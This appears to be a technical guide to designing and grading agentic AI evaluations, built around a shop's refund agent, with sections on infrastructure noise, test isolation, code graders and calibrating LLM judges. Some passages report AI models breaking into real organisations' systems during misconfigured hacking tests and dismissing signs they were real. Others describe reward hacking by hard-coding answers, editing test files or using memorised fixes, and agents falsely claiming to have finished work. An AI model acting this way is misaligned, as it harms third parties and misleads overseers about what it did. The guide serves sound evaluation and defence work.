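The amount of memory on the test machine can change an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a February 2026 experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark with recommended memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's test system had guaranteed each container the recommended amount and killed the container as soon as it went over. As many as 6% of tasks were failing from errors mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The team then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict one (p < 0.01).

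| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline |

Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed because most of the runs that had crashed were not on track to solve the task anyway. Beyond that point, the extra resources helped the agent solve tasks. Between the triple allowance and no limit, errors fell by 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes could explain at most 1.6 points of the rise, even if every rescued run had succeeded.

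One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data science packages, which works with plenty of memory but crashes under a tight limit before the agent has written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory, so the memory limit determines which approach succeeds. Memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Five times the memory raised scores there by 1.54 points.

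Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory for each container and a higher limit at which the system kills it. It suggests keeping the two close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the test settings are known to match. A refund agent needs little memory, but a strict time limit or a slow test copy of the payment service could similarly affect its score.

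### Keeping tests away from real systems

A test environment must also be unable to affect the outside world. If the shop's harness uses the live payment key by mistake, every successful run sends real money to a card. If the email tool is live, real customers may receive emails about invented orders.

Mistakes in setting up a test can do more harm when the test measures hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests built by an outside partner. In each test, the agent had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity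 evaluations* (2026), the misconfiguration came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner, and neither knew about it until a review in July.

The tasks had faults that made the open connection more dangerous. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. One fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, the agent had trouble reaching the fictional company's machines, found the real company online and attacked it. In another test, the agent couldn't reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others before it broke into one. A task is unsolvable if the agent can't reach the target, and a reference solution can reveal this only if somebody runs it in the actual test environment shortly before the test.

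Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks partners to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's own interface, and verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, state what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the connection is open by mistake, but a false claim leaves the agent to guess what else in the description is wrong. Anthropic had previously reviewed mostly samples of runs after they finished, but now says a monitor should watch each run live and stop it if the agent leaves the agreed scope.

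In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that view in September after concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed one incident with clearer signs that the environment was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Testers therefore can't rely on an agent to notice that it has left the test. Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A short script inside the test environment can check this isolation before each batch of refund runs by trying to reach an outside website and the live payment service. The harness should start the batch only if both attempts fail.

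## Grading the result with code

A short program can grade the lamp task as a pass or a fail by checking the final state of the shop's database. Anthropic recommends using code wherever it can do the job, because it is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time. Its main weakness is that it tends to reject correct results that its author didn't foresee. A good run that the grader rejects is a *false fail*, and a bad run that it accepts is a *false pass*.

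### Comparing states and running tests

The simplest method, used by τ-bench, is to compare the final database with a goal state. A grader can also test separate conditions on the final state, as in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write programs to operate nine apps. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), AppWorld's tests check both whether the agent completed the task and whether it changed anything it shouldn't have.

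If the agent saves its work in files, the grader opens them. OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a whole computer, has scripts that inspect the file system, application settings and database contents after the run. Checking only that a file exists is rarely enough, because an agent can create `refunds.xlsx` and leave it empty.

For software, the grader runs tests on the changed code. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to fix a price function that ignores discount codes. One group of tests fails on the old code and must pass on the new code, for example a test that an $80 lamp with a 10% discount code costs $72. The other group passes on the old code and must keep passing, for example a test that shipping still costs $6. SWE-bench uses both kinds of test. The agent sees the bug report and the code but not the tests, and a problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

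### A grader for the lamp refund

The harness saves a copy of the database before the run and another after it, with the rows of each table sorted by ID. The grader compares the two:

```python
def grade_lamp_refund(before, after):
    new = [r for r in after["refunds"] if r not in before["refunds"]]
    if len(new) != 1:
        return False
    refund = new[0]
    correct = (
        refund["order"] == 4471
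        and refund["cents"] == 7200
        and refund["card"] == ORIGINAL_CARD
        and refund["status"] == "paid"
    )
    expected = {**before, "refunds": before["refunds"] + [refund]}
    return correct and after == expected
```

The function first requires exactly one new refund and checks its order, amount, card and status. It then builds the expected database by adding this refund to the old one, and compares the result with the actual database. An agent that makes the right refund but also edits the customer's address fails on the last line. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of comparison, which includes data unrelated to the task. Storing the amount in cents avoids rounding problems.

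A strict comparison has to account for side effects. If the shop's software updates a "last active" time whenever a customer writes in, the grader has to ignore that column or it will reject every run. If the refund tool also sets the order's status to "refunded", the expected database should include that change.

Some effects, such as an email to the wrong customer, don't change the database. The test environment can replace the email service with a stand-in that writes each message to a table, so that the grader can check for unwanted messages. The identity check appears only in the trace, so the grader has to check the agent's tool calls separately. For tasks the agent should refuse, the database check is just `after == before`, and a second check has to confirm that the agent told the customer no.

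### All or nothing, or partial credit

The function above fails a run if a single field is wrong. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but can't process the refund is closer to working than one that fails immediately, but an all-or-nothing score gives both zero. A grader can also add up weighted scores and require a minimum total, or combine a weighted score with a few conditions that every run must meet.

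However, averages of partial scores can mislead. Suppose the lamp task has four equally weighted checks, for the order, the amount, the card and the rest of the database. An agent that always refunds $80 passes three of them and averages 75%. An agent that passes all four checks in three of every four runs, and none in the other, also averages 75%, even though the first agent never refunds the right amount. Equal weighting also penalizes a mistaken $8,000 refund no more than a mistaken $80 one.

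For the refund agent, it makes sense to report an all-or-nothing result for each run, which measures such as pass^k require, and to save the result of each check with it. A developer can then see that a new version has started choosing the right order but still gets the amount wrong.

### When good runs fail

Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's developers report that replacing their own scaffold with Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and correcting faults in nine tasks raised it to 95%.

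Some of those faults came from a sensible attempt to allow for variation. The developers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. The interval's width depends on how much the earlier results differ, so when all three were identical, it shrank to a single number and an answer with a tiny rounding difference failed. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Other tasks had several reasonable interpretations, but the grader accepted only one. The developers manually marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

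When the developers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20% and the faults were much less apparent. Opus 4.5 often used correct methods that the developers hadn't anticipated. Strict graders can therefore lower the score most when an agent is good enough to solve a task in its own way.

A grader can also contradict the instructions. Anthropic describes METR tasks that asked the agent to reach a stated score but whose grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's revision of a set of 170 tasks, removed 15 tasks and updated 53, though 13 of the updates changed only the estimate of how long the task would take a person. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to cheat on.

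In τ-bench, the goal states were often wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked the airline and retail tasks against the written policies. In one retail task, the goal state required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, although the policy allows exchanges only for a different option. In one airline task, it required the agent to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows a certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent had to break the policy to pass.

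*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that is sure of a correct solution looks overconfident if the grader rejects it. Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, has since included corrections from outside audits in τ³-bench, the latest version.

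Opus 4.5 "failed" a τ²-bench flight booking by finding a loophole in the customer's favour. This run is harder to classify, since an airline might not want its agent to look for loopholes. The airline has to decide whether its agent should follow the policy's wording or its intention before anyone can call the run a false fail.

Graders also break over time. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because real websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1. Nine relied on something outside the test environment that had changed, and eight allowed too few resources for at least one valid approach. Another task's instructions asked for PostgreSQL, but its tests expected output for Spark SQL, a different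 database system. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most from the repairs, at 12.1%, and no task remained unsolved.

### When bad runs pass

An agent that does nothing would pass 38% of the original airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that the tasks it passes ask for something the policy forbids, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. On the airline tasks, the do-nothing agent scored higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which solved 35%.

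τ-bench also searches the agent's messages for required text, and in a few tasks the required text comes verbatim from the database. An agent that copied the entire database into its reply would pass those tasks. A search for "$72" in the lamp task would have the same problem. It would accept "I can't refund the $72" and also a message that lists every amount from $1 to $100. The grader should use the database for the amount and, where the wording matters, a language model or a person for the message.

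Tests for code can also be too weak. KernelBench, a benchmark for programs that run on graphics chips, tested each program with random numbers but never changed the shape of the input or how it was stored in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs counted as correct by 31 percentage points. They also cite earlier research on SWE-bench Verified in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix. These false passes made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

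Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers two conditions for a trustworthy result and how developers report their results. The first condition, task validity, is that a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. The do-nothing agent shows a failure of this condition, because it passes without knowing any airline rules. The second, outcome validity, is that the grader should accept a run if and only if the agent succeeded. KernelBench's weak tests violate this condition. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

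### Shortcuts

Some agents get a good score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear cases of models trying to cheat on its tasks. Reward hacking can spoil a test even if the agent has no intention to deceive, as long as there is an easier way to pass than doing the task.

One such route is to find the answer. Agents with web access sometimes come across the original dataset or a site that has copied parts of it, and according to Epoch AI, testers have to keep updating their lists of blocked sites. Answers can also leak in through the scaffold. In December 2025, the public leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed all results from one scaffold because the scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test.

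An agent can also hard-code the result. If the only test of the shop's price function uses the $80 lamp, a function that always returns 72 will pass. Additional tests with other prices and discount codes catch this if the agent can't read them. An agent with access to the tests might also change them. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the agent could write to the benchmark's test files, and Zhu and colleagues showed that it could score 100% without solving any task.

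The main defence is to keep the tests and the reference solution out of the agent's environment and to run the tests only after the agent has stopped. The grader should also check for side effects, such as changes to files the agent had no reason to touch. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new versions of tasks instead of relying on a fixed set, so that looking up answers is less useful. For the lamp task, a script could vary the price, discount and order number and calculate the correct refund each time. Someone should also read traces from runs that passed, especially runs that were unusually short or solved a task no other agent had solved. Automated searches of many traces can find more problems.

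### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Hidden tests make cheating harder, but they can also contain requirements the agent cannot know about. This was a serious problem in SWE-bench, whose tasks come from past changes to open-source projects. Programmers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can reject other fixes that work.

OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks. In 2024, it had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress on this set had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 problems that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every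 issue they raised.

The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't include. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

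The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones a strong model often failed. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't choose could contain more. An agent that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time. Choosing problems that a model failed works well for finding tests that are too strict, but it's a poor way to find ones that are too weak.

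OpenAI also found that the models' training data had included some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included information about the software release that had introduced it. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that a better programmer who hasn't seen the fix would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

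That recommendation didn't last. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI did another audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for the entire public set and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times per task, and then a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task.

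| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently | 286 flagged by an automated filter |
| Faulty tasks | 59.4% of those examined | 27.4% of the full set (agents and researcher); 34.1% (engineers) |
| OpenAI's conclusion | Stop reporting scores; use SWE-bench Pro | About 30% of tasks broken; recommendation withdrawn |

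As before, the faults included overly strict tests and missing requirements, but there were also misleading descriptions and weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The two reviews disagreed most about the weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the review with AI agents in 4.1%. A score of 80.3% is possible on a benchmark with about 30% broken tasks because some broken tasks can still be solved. Weak tests make a task easier, and a model can sometimes guess or remember an unstated requirement.

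Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes two typical errors in the quality labels for tasks of this kind. Reviewers accept a description as clear even though the key information is behind a link the model can't open, or they accept tests that require an exact error message the description never gives. A more active review can help catch such errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) presents an agent that checks the answer keys of database questions by running a series of queries, then writes a report for an expert. For its refund tasks, the shop could similarly have an agent recalculate each expected amount from the order and the policy.

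### Testing the grader

The shop can find many of these faults before it runs the refund agent at all, using scripted runs whose correct verdict is known. It should start with the reference solution, then try an agent that does nothing, and then several deliberately wrong solutions:

| Scripted run | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the grader disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | The expected database is wrong or too strict |
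| Same solution, but with the policy read first | Pass | The grader requires one particular route |
| No tool calls and no message | Fail | The grader accepts an unchanged database |
| $80 refund on order 4471 | Fail | The grader doesn't check the amount |
| $72 refund on order 4480 | Fail | The grader doesn't check the order |
| Two refunds of $72 on order 4471 | Fail | The grader doesn't count refunds |
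| Correct refund and a changed address | Fail | The grader ignores side effects |

The do-nothing agent should also attempt every task where the right answer is a refusal. The database check will pass, so the message check has to fail the run.

Scripts cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. The next step is to run the real agent and read a random sample of both passes and fails, preferably with the verdicts hidden so they don't influence the reader. A trace from a failed run should show clearly what the agent did wrong. For a pass, the reader should check the final database as well as the conversation. If 30 randomly chosen passes from different tasks contain no false pass, the 95% upper bound on the share of false passes is still 9.5%, by the same calculation as for clean runs. If the sample contains errors, the team can use their frequency to correct the overall score.

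Suspiciously regular results are worth investigating. While revising CVE-Bench, a benchmark for hacking web applications, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents passed one type of attack in every trial run. The grader only checked whether anything had contacted a certain server, so agents could pass by contacting it directly, without attacking the application. Fixing this flaw lowered success rates by 10%.

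Each time the team corrects the grader, it should repeat the scripted runs and regrade its earlier results, because scores from the old and new graders aren't comparable. Regrading takes little work if the harness saved the trace of every run and copies of the database from before and after it. Otherwise the team has to run the old version of the agent again, which may no longer be possible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

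## Grading with language models and people

The code grader for the lamp task can check that the customer received $72, but not that the agent's message clearly explains why this is $6 less than the customer paid. Reports are also hard to grade with code. If an agent writes a report on why customers return lamps, a program can check that every link works, but not that the linked pages support the claims. For research reports, Anthropic suggests checking that the sources support each claim, that the report covers the key facts, and that the sources are authoritative.

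Such questions need a person or a *judge*, a language model used as a grader. A judge is cheaper than a person and can grade thousands of runs overnight, but it makes mistakes. To find out how many, a team has to compare the judge's grades with those of people who know the work.

### Building a judge

A judge is a model with a prompt that contains a question, a rubric and some evidence. For the lamp task it could look like this:

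| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the agent explain correctly and clearly why the refund is $72? |
| Pass | The message gives the amount and says that the shop doesn't refund shipping |
| Fail | The message gives no reason, a reason that isn't in the policy, or one that a customer couldn't follow |
| Unknown | Some of the evidence needed is missing or cut off |
| Ignore | Length, politeness, and the agent's own claims of success |
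| Evidence | The conversation, the refund policy, the order and the new row in the refunds table |

Anthropic recommends a structured rubric and a separate judge for each quality, because vague rubrics produce inconsistent verdicts. A judge that answers a single overall question could let a friendly tone make up for a wrong explanation. Anthropic also advises letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so it doesn't have to invent a verdict. The team should report "Unknown" answers separately and have a person review them, since counting them as passes or fails would distort the score.

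A model judge can seem too strict when it is missing evidence. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a model that checked each database change before the agent could make it. The checker received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, the order's status came at character 950, and the checker rejected a valid change five times, mostly citing a lack of confirmation of the status. A judge that receives shortened tool results can make the same error.

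### Calibrating the judge against experts

To calibrate the judge, people who know the work, such as the shop's senior support staff, first label a set of runs as passes or fails. They should see the same evidence as the judge but not its verdicts. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts each labelled 100 traces, 20 from each of five agent configurations. They had the judge's instructions, the success criteria and the database differences, so no disagreement could come from one side having more information.

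The team then splits the labelled runs. If it has 200, it could use 100 to improve the rubric and the prompt and keep the other 100 for a final test, because choosing and testing a prompt on the same cases is a problem for judges too.

The test should report two rates. The *true-pass rate* is the share of good runs that the judge passes, and the *true-fail rate* is the share of bad runs that it fails. Statisticians call them sensitivity and specificity. Raw agreement, the share of all runs on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict, can be misleading when most runs are good. Suppose that the experts pass 90 of 100 runs:

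| Judge | Raw agreement | True-pass rate | True-fail rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every run | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Passes 81 of the 90 good runs and fails 8 of the 10 bad ones | 89% | 90% | 80% | 0.53 |

The judge that passes everything has the higher raw agreement, but it can't detect a single failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

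κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the raw agreement, and c is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall pass rates but gave verdicts independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The useful judge passes 83 runs in total, so c = 0.90 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.764, and κ = (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53.

Agreement can also be high by chance when most runs are bad. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge with a rule-based check of whether agents' tool results supported their answers. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa was only 0.09. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the rule accepted 20.9%. Two unrelated graders with those rates would agree about 75% of the time.

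Kappa also depends on the proportion of good runs. If half the runs were good, the useful judge in the table would have a kappa of 0.70 with the same two error rates, so kappa is hard to interpret without those rates. Estimating both rates also requires enough labelled runs. If a judge marks 8 of 10 bad runs as failures, the 95% interval for its true-fail rate is 44% to 97%, so the labelled set should include more failures than a random sample of a good agent's runs would.

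### Correcting the pass rate

With the two rates, a team can estimate the true pass rate from the judge's verdicts. Let t be the true pass rate, s the judge's true-pass rate and f its true-fail rate. The judge passes a share s of the good runs and, by mistake, a share 1 − f of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate p is

p = t × s + (1 − t) × (1 − f).

Solving for t gives

t = (p + f − 1) / (s + f − 1).

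Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. The size of the correction varies a great deal:

| True-pass rate | True-fail rate | Observed pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 69% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 30% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 70% | 50% |

In the first row, the judge's errors nearly cancel. Of 100 runs, 70 are good, and the judge passes 63 of those and 6 of the 30 bad ones, for a total of 69. A weaker agent produces more bad runs that the judge can pass by mistake, so the same judge gives it double its true score.

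The corrected figure is less certain than the observed one, because the two rates are themselves estimates. If the judge grades n runs, and the experts have labelled g good and b bad runs, the standard error is approximately

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/b + t² s(1 − s)/g ] / (s + f − 1).

In the last row of the table, with 500 judged runs and 50 labelled runs of each kind, the observed 70% has a 95% interval of 66% to 74%, but the corrected 50% has an interval of about 27% to 73%. Judging more runs shrinks only the formula's first term. With a million judged runs, the interval would still be about 30% to 70%, and only more labels could narrow it further. Lee and colleagues adjust this formula slightly for small samples.

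The experts could also grade a random sample of runs without a judge. If the true pass rate is 70%, 200 expert labels alone give a margin of error of about 6.4 points. Using the same 200 labels to correct a judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.8 gives a margin of 6.6 points, however many runs the judge grades. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

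The saving comes mainly from reusing a calibrated judge, for instance after every prompt change. This works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a new version of the refund agent is no better than the old one but writes more convincing messages when it fails, so the judge's true-fail rate drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The observed pass rate rises from 69% to 75%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an apparent improvement from 70% to 79%.

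Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. On biology exam questions, one judge's s + f − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Sharing one calibration between models could make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends checking s + f − 1 for each model before trusting a correction, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. The shop should therefore label a fresh sample of runs for each major new version of its agent.

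### How accurate judges are on agent runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad comparison of judges on web agents. Experts labelled 1,302 traces from five benchmarks, and the researchers tested 12 judges against those labels. The best judge had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had a precision of 83.8% but rejected 44% of the runs that the experts accepted.

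Later judges have done better on similar work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of building a judge with five models, using 931 traces of agents operating phone apps. Nine graduate students labelled the traces, with two to four people per trace. About half the runs were successful, so raw accuracy is informative. The best combination, Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and 48 small screenshots, was right 90.9% of the time. More elaborate methods were no more reliable. With GPT-5-mini, the simple judge tied with one that used six times as many tokens. One model tended to reject good runs, while another tended to accept bad ones.

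Narrow questions can produce even higher agreement. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 used detailed rubrics to judge runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 tasks, making 941 decisions. These matched human judgments 96% of the time (kappa 0.90 to 0.91), and two runs of the judge differed from each other about as often as either differed from the human judgments.

The results for customer service are much worse. Im collected 2,160 runs from τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. A GPT-4.1-mini judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark's own grading on only 56.2% of runs, so a consistent judge can still be wrong. Two people then labelled 120 of the runs. They found that in 11 runs the agent had changed the database when the policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling an ineligible reservation, and that in another 55 it had done everything right.

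| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| τ²-bench's own grading | 0 | 9 |
| Code that checks only whether a change was expected and whether one happened | 0 | 2 |

When given the policy, the stronger judge rejected almost every run, including most of the correct ones. The simple code check did best on these two counts, but it can't distinguish a $72 refund from an $80 one. It missed 25 runs in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The numbers are small, and Im chose the 120 runs partly based on how the graders disagreed, so the counts don't show how often each error occurs in ordinary use.

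When the sample is weighted to match all 2,160 runs, Im's figures imply that the agent handled the task correctly in about 57% of runs, while the GPT-4.1-mini judge passed about 95%. The judge caught only about 8% of the runs that should have failed. Correcting the score for the judge's errors is useless when that rate is so low, because an error of 3 percentage points in the rate would move the corrected score from 57% to 74%.

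The phone and customer service results may differ because the evidence differs. A screenshot often shows the outcome directly, while a polite conversation reads much the same whether or not the policy allowed the cancellation.

### What misleads a judge

A judge can mistake the agent's account of its work for evidence. Advani tested five judges on the τ²-bench runs in which agents claimed actions that never happened. Each judge's score was the probability that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best of 25 combinations of model and prompt scored 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They rated runs with phrases such as "has been processed" as much more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the outcome. Removing the closing message raised the best judge's score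 slightly, from 0.58 to 0.64.

A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on new tasks. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. However, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline runs and used on retail ones. The judges in this test were models from 2024 and 2025, but GPT-5.6 Sol also approved more than half of the forbidden changes in Im's study when it wasn't given the policy.

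Coding agents' reports can be just as misleading. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. The page still requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect. A judge that read only the report and the edited line would have no evidence that the change had failed.

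Judges also have biases that don't depend on what the agent claims. When they compare two answers, they may favour the first or the longer one, and some favour answers from their own model. Asking twice with the order swapped reveals a bias towards the first answer, and using a judge model that none of the agents use prevents it from favouring its own answers. *BabelJudge* (2026) also covers errors specific to traces, such as failing to notice a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a wrong value passed to a real one. It tests for these errors by damaging a correct trace and checking whether the judge still prefers the original. The shop could do the same by changing 72 to 80 in a copy of a good refund trace.

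Long traces make grading harder. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 coding-agent runs. Judges matched the majority label well on narrow checks, such as file reading and resource use, but struggled to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log. Showing the judge more of the run helps up to a point. In the phone study by Wang and colleagues, going from one screenshot to 48 raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points, but spreading the same number of pixels over 192 tiny screenshots lowered it by 3 to 4 points. For the refund agent, it is better to have code pick out the relevant steps and ask the judge about those. Some judges are also asked to name the step that went wrong, which is a separate and harder task.

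### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge can itself be an agent, with tools to open files, query the database or look up a source, so it doesn't have to rely on the trace. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AJ-Bench* on 516 labelled traces from 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the evaluated agent's actions to restore the final state, then let the judge explore it.

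Tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. F1 combines precision and the true-pass rate on a scale from 0 to 100. Allowing more tool calls helped, but more reasoning didn't always help. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored 75.1 without tools, so tools didn't always make up for using a weaker model. The gains from tools were largest for office documents and smallest for databases, where GPT-5-mini improved by less than 2 points.

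Comparing the database directly is therefore still the better way to grade the refund. A judge with tools makes more sense for the report on lamp returns, because it can open each source and look for the claim. The shop should give the judge read-only access so that it can't change the outcome it is grading.

### When the experts disagree

People don't always agree on what counts as a success. On web tasks, a second expert agreed with the first on 89.3% of the runs that Lù and colleagues had labelled twice, and the figure in the phone study was similar, 88.4%. Judging whether an agent followed a policy is harder. The two people in Im's study had a kappa of 0.69 on whether the agent handled the task correctly, but only 0.31 on whether it complied with the policy, even after they had met to agree on a criterion and labelled the policy question again. Relabelling raised their raw agreement from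 65% to 74%, but mainly because both answered "compliant" more often. None of the four main graders Im compared did better on this question than a rule that calls every run compliant.

Low agreement often means that the rubric is unclear, and the shop has to settle the standard, as it does for an ambiguous task. Some disagreements remain even with a good rubric, such as whether a message shows enough sympathy. The shop can then have several people label each run and report how they split, or let one person decide and say so.

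The experts' agreement with each other is also a fair standard for the judge. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares it with the judge's agreement with the experts, both on individual traces and on each model's average score. Averages can be reliable even when single verdicts aren't, because averaging partly cancels random errors, but it doesn't correct a judge's tendency to pass bad runs.

Even after correction, a judge's pass rate estimates how often these experts would pass the agent's runs under this rubric. If the experts are wrong about the policy, the correction will reproduce their mistake. A score of 85% for clear explanations means the shop's staff would find about 85% of the explanations clear, but customers may disagree.

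## Repeating runs and measuring uncertainty

With a perfect grader, the shop can determine whether one run of the lamp task succeeded, but not how often the next hundred runs will succeed. To estimate that rate, the shop has to repeat the task, calculate a score from the results, and work out how far off the score could be by chance.

### Why identical runs differ

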